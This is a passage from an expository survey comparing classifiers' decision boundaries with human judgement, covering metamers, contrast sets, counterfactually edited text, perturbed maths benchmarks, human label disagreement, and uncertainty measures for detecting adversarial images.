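| Middle layer | 88.3% | 98.5% | 25.6% | 85.7% |
| Late layer | 12.1% | 99.0% | 63.6% | 88.8% |

For the ordinary network, metamers from deeper layers are harder to recognise, while Stretch-and-Squeeze images from deeper layers are easier. Human participants found the ordinary network's late-layer Stretch-and-Squeeze images the easiest of the three kinds to recognise, but found the robust network's the hardest.

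These results don't contradict Feather and colleagues, because the two methods use the late layer in nearly opposite ways. A late-layer metamer keeps the layer's activity the same, so it shows which image changes leave that activity unaffected. A late-layer Stretch-and-Squeeze image changes the activity as much as possible while preserving only a single class output, so it shows which image changes affect the layer but not that output, such as a different viewpoint or several copies of the object.

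The generator also helps because it was trained on natural images, so it tends to produce pictures with shapes and surfaces rather than noise, much like Nanda and colleagues' second version of R. The 63.6% therefore shows that an ordinary network is invariant to some large changes that leave an object recognisable, but not that most of the changes it is invariant to are of this kind.

The metamers in this comparison may also have been poor. In the ordinary network's late layer, their average distance from the originals was 357, while two photographs of the same class were 385 apart. In the robust network, the figures were 8 and 239. Feather and colleagues' first check would probably have rejected the ordinary network's metamers, so the 12.1% may reflect a failed search more than what the layer discards.

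### Graphs, and metamers for people

Xu and colleagues extended metamers to graph neural networks, which label the items in a network of links, such as papers that cite one another. They kept the links fixed and searched for new descriptions of the items that produced the same activity in the first layer. On two citation datasets, the new descriptions were only 8% to 15% similar to the originals, but 93% to 97% of the items kept their labels. Descriptions could differ even more and still match in deeper layers. Adversarial training reduced the effect but did not remove it.

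When Xu and colleagues changed the links instead, only about 80% of the labels stayed the same, even though the new graphs were very similar to the old ones. They conclude that the two networks they tested have no metamers of this kind, but the search may have missed them. They also interpret the results for descriptions as a departure from human intuition, but they didn't ask people to label the items, and a low similarity score doesn't establish that the correct label has changed.

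Two recent studies look for metamers for people instead. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 45 people as they looked at a scene. A diffusion model then generated a new scene from the parts they had looked at and a blurred copy of the whole scene. Five seconds later, participants saw either the original or the new scene for a fifth of a second, and they often judged the new one to be the same. Similarity in high-level content best predicted these judgements. These are metamers in a looser sense than matching colours are, because people were comparing a brief view with a memory.

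*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) searched for the point at which people begin to notice a change to a photograph. A program altered the photograph in directions taken from the early, middle or late layers of a robust ResNet50. Eight participants saw the original and the altered version, then one of the two again, and said which it was. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake.

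People needed larger changes to notice a difference in the early layer's directions than in the late layer's. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early layer is less well aligned with human vision. This is compatible with the recognisable early-layer metamers in Feather and colleagues' study, which tested whether people notice changes that a layer doesn't respond to, rather than changes that it does. An early layer can preserve everything people need to recognise an object and still respond to details they can't see. Kamao and colleagues tested only three directions per layer and showed the images away from the centre of gaze, where vision is less sharp.

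## Small edits to text: contrast sets and altered questions

Text has no natural norm ball. A pixel can become 1/255 brighter without anyone noticing, but the smallest edit to a sentence changes a whole character or word, and one word can reverse the meaning. "The film was good" is closer to "the film was bad" than to "I enjoyed this movie" when measured by the number of changed words, although people would group it with "I enjoyed this movie". Researchers who want small edits with a known effect on the human label therefore often have people write them.

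### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from the same idea as the work on images. A text x has a neighbourhood of texts x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each with its correct label. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually chosen so that the correct label differs from that of x. They leave the distance d undefined and rely on experts to judge which edits are small.

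One of their examples comes from MATRES, a dataset about the order of events: "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." Here the picking came first, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. The edited sentence is a counterfactual input if a model gets both versions right, and an invariant input if the model still answers that the picking came first.

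Ordinary test sets can miss such errors because they share the quirks of the training data. In SNLI, a dataset where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the answer is yes. In DROP, which tests arithmetic on facts from a passage, the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2. A model that relies on these patterns does well on the test set too. A small edit changes the answer but keeps most of the patterns.

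Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and used them to test models that were among the best at the time, such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Most edits took one to three minutes, and the editors didn't see any model's answers, so that their edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. The consistency column gives the percentage of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right. The other scores are also percentages, but not all are simple accuracies.

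| Dataset | Task | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is a statement for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
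| DROP | Arithmetic on facts in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How often or how long do things happen? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The consistency scores aren't comparable between datasets, because a single mistake makes the whole set count as wrong and the sets differ in size. An IMDb set has one edited review, while a BoolQ set has almost five edited questions on average.

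The model got 15.8% of the edited film reviews wrong. Because there are only two labels, each of these is an invariant input if the model had been right about the original. For another 6.4% of the pairs, the model was right only about the edited review. It gave both reviews the same answer there too, but the original doesn't qualify as a reference input because the model got it wrong.

The lowest scores could mean that the edited questions were harder. To check, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions for each of four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. The models' scores fell further on all four, but extra difficulty may explain a good part of their 15.1-point drop on Quoref.

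The grammar result (UD English) shows that a high average score can hide a specific weakness. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The program Gardner and colleagues tested scores 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark but handled only 17.3% of these pairs consistently. They conclude that it relied on the words before the phrase and mostly ignored the phrase itself.

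As with attacks on images, passing a contrast set proves much less than failing one, because experts can't write every nearby text.

### Training on edited reviews

A year earlier, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had used similar edits for training as well as testing in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the description of a scene in a sports movie from "one of the worst" to "one of the wildest" and raised the score from 3 stars to 8.

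The table gives the accuracy of two models, BERT and a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
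| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Some of the errors can be explained by what a simpler, linear classifier had learned, which was to treat "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Workers didn't change the genre when they reversed the sentiment, so in the combined data "horror" appeared about equally often with both labels and no longer helped predict them. BERT had less to gain, which Kaushik and colleagues suggest may be because it had already been trained on much more text.

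For SNLI, workers revised one of the two sentences and left the other unchanged. A network that received only the second sentence got 69.0% of the original pairs right, about twice chance. When workers had revised the first sentence, the network's accuracy fell to 15.4%. The edit didn't change the sentence it received, so its answer stayed the same, and every pair it had got right became an invariant input. BERT received both sentences and had trained on 500,000 pairs, but its accuracy also fell, from 90.4% to 54.3%.

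Models might also learn the editors' habits. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits evidently leave traces. Tests on other kinds of text are therefore better evidence that the training helped. On Amazon, Twitter and Yelp data, training on original and revised reviews together beat training on the same number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons. The Bi-LSTM's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 65.9% to 82.7%.

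*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes how this kind of training, meant to remove misleading patterns, can also make a model ignore useful evidence. Suppose a bad review contains harsh adjectives and complaints about the plot, and workers reverse only the adjectives. The complaints then appear with both labels, just as "horror" does, so the model learns to ignore them too.

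### Editing until the model's answer changes

Contrast sets start from the human label. MiCE, a method from Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, starts from the model's answer and looks for a small edit that changes it, much as the search for a counterfactual explanation does with a loan application:

1. Use gradients to find the words that most affect the model's answer, and blank them out.
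2. Train a second language model to fill in the blanks, given the rest of the text and the label.
3. For a new text, blank out some of the influential words, supply the label of the desired answer and generate 15 versions.
4. Vary the share of blanked words between 0% and 55% to find a small edit that changes the answer, with up to three rounds of editing.

The method changed a RoBERTa model's answer on all 5,000 film reviews tested, editing about 17% of the words on average. On reading-comprehension questions from RACE, it changed the answer 91.5% of the time and edited about a third of the words.

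One of the edited reviews praises a wartime film's characters and acting, and ends with a score of 7/10. Changing the score to 4/10 made the model call the review negative. If people still consider it positive, the edit has produced an adversarial input. But some readers would take the score as the reviewer's verdict, so the correct label may be uncertain. Either way, a developer learns that the model relied on the score. In 902 reviews that needed only very small edits, Ross and colleagues found that MiCE changed numerical scores much more often than their frequency would predict.

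They also compared MiCE with the human edits from Gardner and colleagues, using 76 reviews for which the human edit had changed the model's answer. MiCE edited 18% of the words and people edited 15%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. Both kinds of edit move the review across the model's boundary, but only the human edits were designed to cross the human boundary as well. MiCE's success rate doesn't distinguish counterfactual inputs from adversarial ones.

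A RACE example fits neither kind. After a frightening flight in a friend's small plane, a man jokingly thanks the friend for "those two trips", his first and his last. The model wrongly answered that he had gone up twice. When MiCE changed "trips" to "tricks", the model correctly answered "only once". The edit didn't change the right answer, so this example resembles the doctored test images that make a poor classifier look good.

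### Fickle and obstinate errors

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model fickle if it is prone to adversarial inputs and obstinate if it is prone to invariant ones. In one example, BERT correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in one question made BERT classify them as different. With "sameness" in place of "difference", BERT still classified them as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

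To produce such errors automatically, they replaced words with synonyms or antonyms. A list of permitted synonyms takes the place of the norm ball. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible versions. The synonym attack could change any number of words, while the antonym attack could change only one.

They then trained models to resist synonym substitutions with SAFER, which randomly swaps in synonyms during training. The table gives results for RoBERTa on MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but with more varied sentences. A2T is a more traditional form of adversarial training, and BAT is the paper's own remedy.

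| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| BAT | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made the model much less fickle but more obstinate, the same trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues found for images. It had the same effect on BERT, and on question pairs as well as MNLI. But adversarial training doesn't always produce this trade-off. With A2T, RoBERTa's obstinacy on MNLI barely changed, and BERT became less obstinate on the question pairs, where the antonym attack's success rate fell from 44.9% to 36.3%. The trade-off also depends on the type of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on the question pairs but no significant one on MNLI.

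BAT trains on both kinds of edit. For a text x with a synonym version x_f and an antonym version x_o, it adds a penalty proportional to

max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

Here d is the distance between the network's representations of two texts. The penalty is zero once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least m. This learned distance takes the place of the missing norm ball and should follow meaning more closely. The improvement may not extend to other edits, because the training and the test used the same kinds of word substitution. BAT also loses most of the resistance to synonyms that SAFER achieved.

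All these success rates depend on assumptions about the human label. Chen and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" doesn't change whether the sentence entails "we should have some outdoor activities". The antonym attack would count an unchanged answer as an error, even though it would be correct. They chose tasks in which an antonym usually changes the label, so such cases should be a minority.

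### When an unchanged answer is correct

The right response to an edit also depends on the task. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should reverse a model's prediction of the reviewer's opinion, but it may be irrelevant to whether other shoppers will find the review helpful. A model that predicts helpfulness should therefore have counterfactual invariance to sentiment, meaning that its prediction stays the same when only the opinion changes.

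Nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written in a different mood. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that an invariant model must meet on ordinary data. Let Y be the label, f(X) the model's prediction, and Z the thing that shouldn't matter. The condition depends on what causes what:

- **The label shapes the text**, as a reviewer's star rating shapes a film review. Among reviews with the same label, the predictions should have the same distribution whatever Z is. In symbols, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
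- **The text shapes the label**, as a review earns its helpful votes. If Z and Y are linked only because something else influences both, the predictions should have the same distribution for every Z across all reviews, or f(X) ⊥ Z.

During training, a penalty on the gap between the distributions pushes the model towards the chosen condition. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues planted a meaningless signal in some Amazon reviews by replacing common words such as "the" with "thexxxxx". The ratings had shaped these reviews, so the first condition was the right one. With the penalty for that condition, adding or removing the signal changed only 1.4% of the model's answers. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of it also reduced accuracy.

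On unaltered reviews, the wrong penalty could even do harm. It made a model that predicted a product's category more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. So a developer has to know how the data arose before choosing a penalty, and may not be able to tell this from the data alone.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee invariance. If changing Z raised half the predictions and lowered the other half by the same amounts, the overall distribution could stay the same while every individual prediction changed. Full invariance also discards useful information when Z affects the label. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more helpful review, and a model that ignores everything sentiment influences can't use the extra length to predict helpfulness.

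### Problems that defeat the memorised method

By early 2025, the best language models could solve more than 90% of MATH, a collection of problems from American school competitions. Some of that success might have come from memorised methods. To test this, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students edit 279 of the hardest problems in two ways for *MATH-Perturb*. The simple edit, usually a different number, leaves the original method usable. The hard edit also changes little of the text, but it makes that method fail. Both edits change the correct answer, so the edited problems are counterfactual inputs.

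Measured text similarity hardly distinguishes the two kinds of edit. Huang and colleagues used a standard text-similarity model to match each edited problem to its source among the 279 originals, and the model nearly always ranked the correct source first, even after a hard edit.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The chance that the three have consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. That requires three consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. This invariant error was not stable, since the model got the problem right in 10 of 20 attempts.

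| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The hard edits also make the problems more difficult, so the drop in the last column combines the effects of memorisation and added difficulty. Huang and colleagues checked 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. By these rough estimates, most of the errors had other causes.

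For most of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits repeated the original problem's answer. Only the problems that produced these repeats can be invariant inputs in the strict sense. In the other errors, the model gave a new answer that was also wrong, like a classifier that calls an altered 3 an 8 when people see a 5. A model can also apply the original problem's method and get a new number, so counting repeated answers underestimates the effect of memorisation.

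Showing a model the original problem and its solution first helped with some hard edits but misled the model on others, for a net gain of less than five points in most cases.

These scores are no guide to current models. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) cites many studies as evidence that language models match patterns without real mathematical understanding, but that view has held up poorly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) opens with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Models could not have memorised a solution, because none existed. They may still apply the wrong method to a question that looks familiar, but the 2025 results don't measure how often that happens now.

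### Easy questions asked in four versions

Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark from Google, tests whether models are reliable on questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout.

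The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They were right on 80.5% to 92.4% of the families, 85.8% on average, when they had to be consistent across repeated tries and the variants in a family. All five succeeded at least once on every family, so they were able to answer correctly, but not reliably. One weaker model was consistently right on only 18.6% of the families.

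Part of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row right 61% of the time. Rewording can be said to confuse a model only if it causes more failures than repeating the same question does, so a score of 86% is not evidence of confusion by itself.

The errors are of different kinds. If a variant changes only the wording and the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one, it is an adversarial input. If a variant changes the number of steaming mugs and the model gives the old count, it is an invariant input. When a model gives different answers to exactly the same question, there is no edit, so the closest match is an uncertain input, although the uncertainty is only in the model, since people would agree on the answer.

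Rewording a prompt can change a model's score even when the task has no correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores descriptions of invented alien creatures for novelty, found that five wordings of the same request produced different scores and only partly preserved the ranking of the models. None of the five kinds applies here, because each requires a correct answer, but a comparison between models could still depend on how the prompt is worded.

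Models also fail more often on Humanity's First Exam than they would on a random sample of easy questions, because an original question qualified only if at least one of five models from 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The kinds of errors may be more informative than their number. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text and symbols.

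## Uncertain inputs: images on which people disagree

If half of a panel calls a blurry photograph a cat and the other half calls it a dog, a model's answer has no single human label to match. Researchers call such images "uncertain", but they also use the word for models in two senses. A model may be uncertain because it gives its top two classes almost the same probability, or because it has seen so little training data resembling the input that its answer is close to arbitrary, even if it gives one class a high probability.

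### Measuring disagreement

Entropy measures how evenly votes or probabilities are spread over the classes:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose class i, or the probability a model assigns to class i. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 bits, a 90/10 split between two labels has about 0.47 bits, and a 50/50 split has 1 bit.

Entropy alone can't distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. To separate them, Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compare several versions of a network, made by randomly switching off some of its units (dropout). They compute the entropy of the versions' average probabilities, then subtract the average entropy of the individual versions. The difference, called mutual information, is high when the versions' predictions conflict.

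Suppose two versions of a model each give a digit a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 50% chance of being a 7. Their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each version's prediction, so the mutual information is 0. The digit is ambiguous under both versions, and more training data wouldn't settle it. If one version instead gives a 100% chance of a 1 and the other a 100% chance of a 7, the average is still 50/50, but each version's prediction has an entropy of 0. The mutual information is then 1 bit, and more data would probably help.

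Smith and Gal measured entropy and mutual information on blends of two MNIST digits. Some blends were plausible digits halfway between two classes, and others were one digit overlaid on another, unlike anything in the training data. Entropy rose for both kinds, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the overlaid digits.

### Fifty-one labels for each photograph

Most datasets record one label per image, so they can't show where people disagree. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called CIFAR-10H by paying 2,571 people to label the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. Each person labelled 200 of them, choosing one of ten classes for each. After dropping 14 people who failed checks on obvious images, the researchers had 511,400 judgements, about 51 per photograph. Most of the disagreement was in about 30%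 of the photographs.

They then trained eight networks to predict the proportion of people who chose each label, instead of a single label. For a photograph that 70% of people call a cat and 30% a dog, the loss is lowest when the network gives those same probabilities. Training on the proportions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar images, such as zebras that had to be labelled "horse". The networks were also much less confident when they were wrong.

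The claim about robustness is weaker. Under the fast gradient sign method, networks trained on human proportions were more accurate than those trained on ordinary labels for five of the eight architectures, by up to 12 percentage points, but less accurate for two. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and to 1% with human ones. Peterson and colleagues emphasise that the gradient-sign attack produced about half as much loss in the networks trained on human proportions. But loss also halves when a network gives the correct class a probability of 1% instead of 0.01%, and the network still answers wrongly.

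Collecting many labels can also correct mistakes in the original ones, which might explain some of the gain in accuracy. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from that of the label proportions by training networks on the original labels, on new majority labels and on the full proportions. To collect the new labels, they asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits in an image, with about six people per image. Some images came from MNIST and the others from Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of synthetic blends labelled by a classifier. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for LeNet, a small image network.

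| Test images | From original to majority label | From majority label to proportions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, people unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| MNIST, people divided | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Synthetic, people unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic, people divided | +4.4 | +4.4 |

The proportions therefore help even when the top label stays the same. Their larger benefit was to bring the networks' probabilities much closer to people's on images that people disagreed about. The networks were small and the images were all digits, so the gains may differ in size on photographs.

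People were divided on 40% of the MNIST digits when they could accept several digits at once as answers. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, people were almost always unanimous about unaltered digits. The answer format probably explains part of the difference.

### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and compared the networks' uncertainty with people's votes in CIFAR-10H. The correlation between the entropy of a single network's predictions and the entropy of people's votes was only 0.24 to 0.35. On photographs of facial expressions, where the training labels were majority votes, it was 0.41 to 0.55.

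On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, all eight networks gave the same answer while people were divided. Singh and Pakrashi call this a critical failure, which seems too strong, because people count as divided on a photograph if just one vote out of 51 differs from the rest. If people clicked the wrong label 1% of the time, they would count as divided on about 40% of unambiguous photographs. The networks' answer was wrong on only 8 of these 5,044 photographs.

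They also tested the common safeguard of accepting a model's answer only when its confidence is high. A threshold of 95% average confidence let through 84% of the photographs, and their average human entropy was still about three-quarters of that for the whole set. One or two stray votes per photograph could produce about that much entropy, though there could still be a few photographs on which people were badly split. For facial expressions, the threshold let through 49% of the photographs, with almost two-thirds of the average disagreement. Stray votes are a less likely explanation for this disagreement, since each photograph had at most ten raters.

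### Digits generated on the boundary

The researchers behind *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* worked in the other direction. They generated digits on networks' boundaries and then checked whether people were divided:

1. Train five classifiers on MNIST, ranging from logistic regression, a simple linear method, to a vision transformer. Also train a diffusion model to generate digits.
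2. Choose two target digits, such as 3 and 7, and start the diffusion model from random noise.
3. After each denoising step, adjust the image to lower a loss. For half of the images, the loss is −½ log p(3) − ½ log p(7), which is lowest when one classifier gives both digits a probability of 50%. For the other half it is −log p₁(3) − log p₂(7), which is lowest when one classifier is certain of a 3 and another of a 7.
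4. Also push the image towards something people would accept as a digit, using a network trained on 276 people's answers to that question.
5. Keep the image only if the single classifier gives its top two digits more than 40% each, or if each of the two classifiers gives its own target more than 90%.

Without the diffusion model, the images were so noisy that people's answers were nearly random.

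The researchers recruited 400 people to label 500 images each, and excluded 154 who mislabeled too many plain MNIST digits. The other 246 gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. About half of the images had a human entropy near zero, so they were on a network's boundary but clear to people. More than 35% of the images aimed at 1 and 7, or at 4 and 9, divided people between the two targets, compared with fewer than 3% of those aimed at 1 and 8.

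These figures are rough because each image received only about six answers. An image counted as a success if at least 80% of its answers were for the two target digits and each target got at least 10%, so one vote for the less popular digit was enough to meet the 10% threshold. An image that would split a large panel 90/10 would get six identical answers about half the time.

Before further training, the entropy of one of the classifiers, a small VGG network, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the entropy of people's answers. The search may have weakened this correlation, because it had deliberately made VGG either undecided or confident on about 30% of the images. After the researchers trained VGG on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74 on images held back from training, which suggests that the network could learn where people disagree.

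The synthetic digits in Pavlovic and colleagues' study are further evidence that ambiguity for a model isn't the same as ambiguity for people. People were unanimous on almost a fifth of the digits, and their majority label differed from the classifier's label on about a third.

### Predicting one person's answers

For each participant, the researchers also trained a copy of each network further on some of that person's answers. This improved predictions of the person's other answers by about 5 percentage points on average, with gains for 241 of the 246 participants. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from stable differences between people, such as a tendency to read a closed 4 as a 9, and not just from careless clicks.

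They then used these personal models to try to get two people to give different answers. Eighteen new participants, tested in 18 pairs, each labelled about 500 digits. For each pair, the researchers generated about 180 new images that one person's model labelled as one digit and the other person's model as another. The two people chose different target digits about 3 percentage points more often than they had on the first set. When they chose different targets, their choices matched the models' predictions about 12 points more often.

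The "manipulation" in this study consisted of producing images that were somewhat better at dividing a particular pair of people. It did not involve changing someone's answer to an image they had already labelled. A similar experiment with photographs in nine broad ImageNet classes also found individual differences, though training the model on each person's answers improved predictions by only about 2 points.

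### When a boundary becomes a band

If people's answers change gradually from one class to another, the human boundary has a width as well as a position. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, measured both. They had an image generator mix the concepts of a duck and a rabbit in different proportions, asked people which animal they saw, and fitted the curve

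P(rabbit) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(α − α₀)))

α is the share of rabbit in the mix, α₀ is the share at which half of the answers are "rabbit", and β is the steepness. With α₀ = 0.5 and β = 20, for example, the proportion of "rabbit" answers rises from 10% to 90% as α goes from 0.39 to 0.61. Doubling β would halve the width of this band.

In images that mixed a duck with a rabbit, eight ImageNet classifiers switched to "rabbit" at a lower share of rabbit than people did, and most switched more abruptly. Between the two switching points, a classifier favours "rabbit" while most people still see a duck. Compared with a clear picture of a duck, such an image changes the classifier's answer but not most people's, so by their judgement it is adversarial, though nobody designed it as an attack. The differences were smaller for mixtures of elephants and rabbits, and AlexNet, the oldest of the classifiers, leaned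 towards "elephant" instead.

When people disagree about an image, its category can depend on whose label is used. Suppose someone alters a clear 3 until 60% of people see a 5 and 40% still see a 3. If the model switches to 5, the input is counterfactual for the 60% and adversarial for the 40%. If the model stays at 3, the input is invariant for the 60% and locally robust for the 40%. A majority vote would label it 5, while the 70% rule that Tramèr and colleagues used would leave it without a new label.

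People may disagree about an altered digit because each person has a sharp boundary in a slightly different place, in which case the digit still has a definite kind for each of them. The success of the personal models suggests that these differences explain part of the disagreement. But if someone would answer 3 today and 5 tomorrow, the digit has no fixed label even for that person, and none of these studies measured how often that happens.

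### Does low confidence mean easy to attack?

An input with two nearly tied classes seems likely to be close to the model's boundary, so a small change should flip the answer. Some methods save time in adversarial training by attacking only the images the model is least certain about.

But a model's confidence doesn't measure an input's distance from the boundary. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the model turns its sum s = x₁ + 2x₂ into a probability of plus, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At (1, 1) the sum is 3, so the probability is 95%. Multiplying both weights by 10 raises it to almost 100% without moving the boundary. Within one linear model, confidence still always increases with distance from the boundary. In a deep network the slope varies from place to place, so an input classified with high confidence can be closer to the boundary than one classified with low confidence.

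In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) tested how well a network's confidence predicts how easily an image can be attacked. For each CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image, they used the gradient-sign method to estimate the smallest change that would flip a network's answer. They called an image attackable if this change was below a low threshold and robust if it was above a much higher one. They also trained a small detector on the internal activity of three networks and tested it on a fourth network not used in training.

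The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant images that were found. A perfect score is 1. "Robust for all networks" means the image was hard to attack on all four networks.

| Images to find | Fourth network's confidence | Other three networks' confidence | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attackable | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
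| CIFAR-100, attackable | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-10, robust for all networks | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| CIFAR-100, robust for all networks | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

Low confidence did about as well as the detector at finding attackable images. This is a modest result, since flagging every image would score 0.67 if half of them were attackable. High confidence was almost useless for finding images that were robust in all four networks. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate substitute for distance to the boundary. In one of their results, however, confidence outscored the detector, 0.501 to 0.435, at finding CIFAR-10 images that were robust in the fourth network, whether or not they were robust in the others.

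### Why wrong answers can be confident

An attack that stopped just past the boundary would leave the model almost undecided. Most attacks go further, because they try to raise either the loss, as far as the norm ball allows, or the probability of a chosen wrong class. In the two-coordinate example, the model's probability for minus is 73% at (1, −1) and more than 99% at (1, −3), although people still label the input plus. Smith and Gal point out that pushing probability towards one class also reduces entropy, so a successful attack tends to make the model look certain.

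They tested whether uncertainty could reveal attacks on a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen attacked photograph had higher uncertainty than an unattacked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The unattacked photographs included some with random noise.

| Attack, at the smaller of two sizes | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
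| One gradient step | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Repeated steps | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Under the two stronger attacks, entropy was nearly always lower for the attacked photograph. A detector could flag unusually confident answers, but an attacker could avoid detection by stopping the attack sooner. Mutual information did better, which fits the idea that attacked photographs are unfamiliar rather than ambiguous. But mutual information can never exceed entropy, so both measures fail when an attack makes every version of the network confident in the same wrong class.

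Dropout also misses some unfamiliar inputs. Smith and Gal found regions of the input space where a digit classifier was confident about essentially nonsense images, including one that it labelled a 2. Combining several networks trained from different starting points removed some, but not all, of these regions.

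## Whether robust classifiers share people's boundaries

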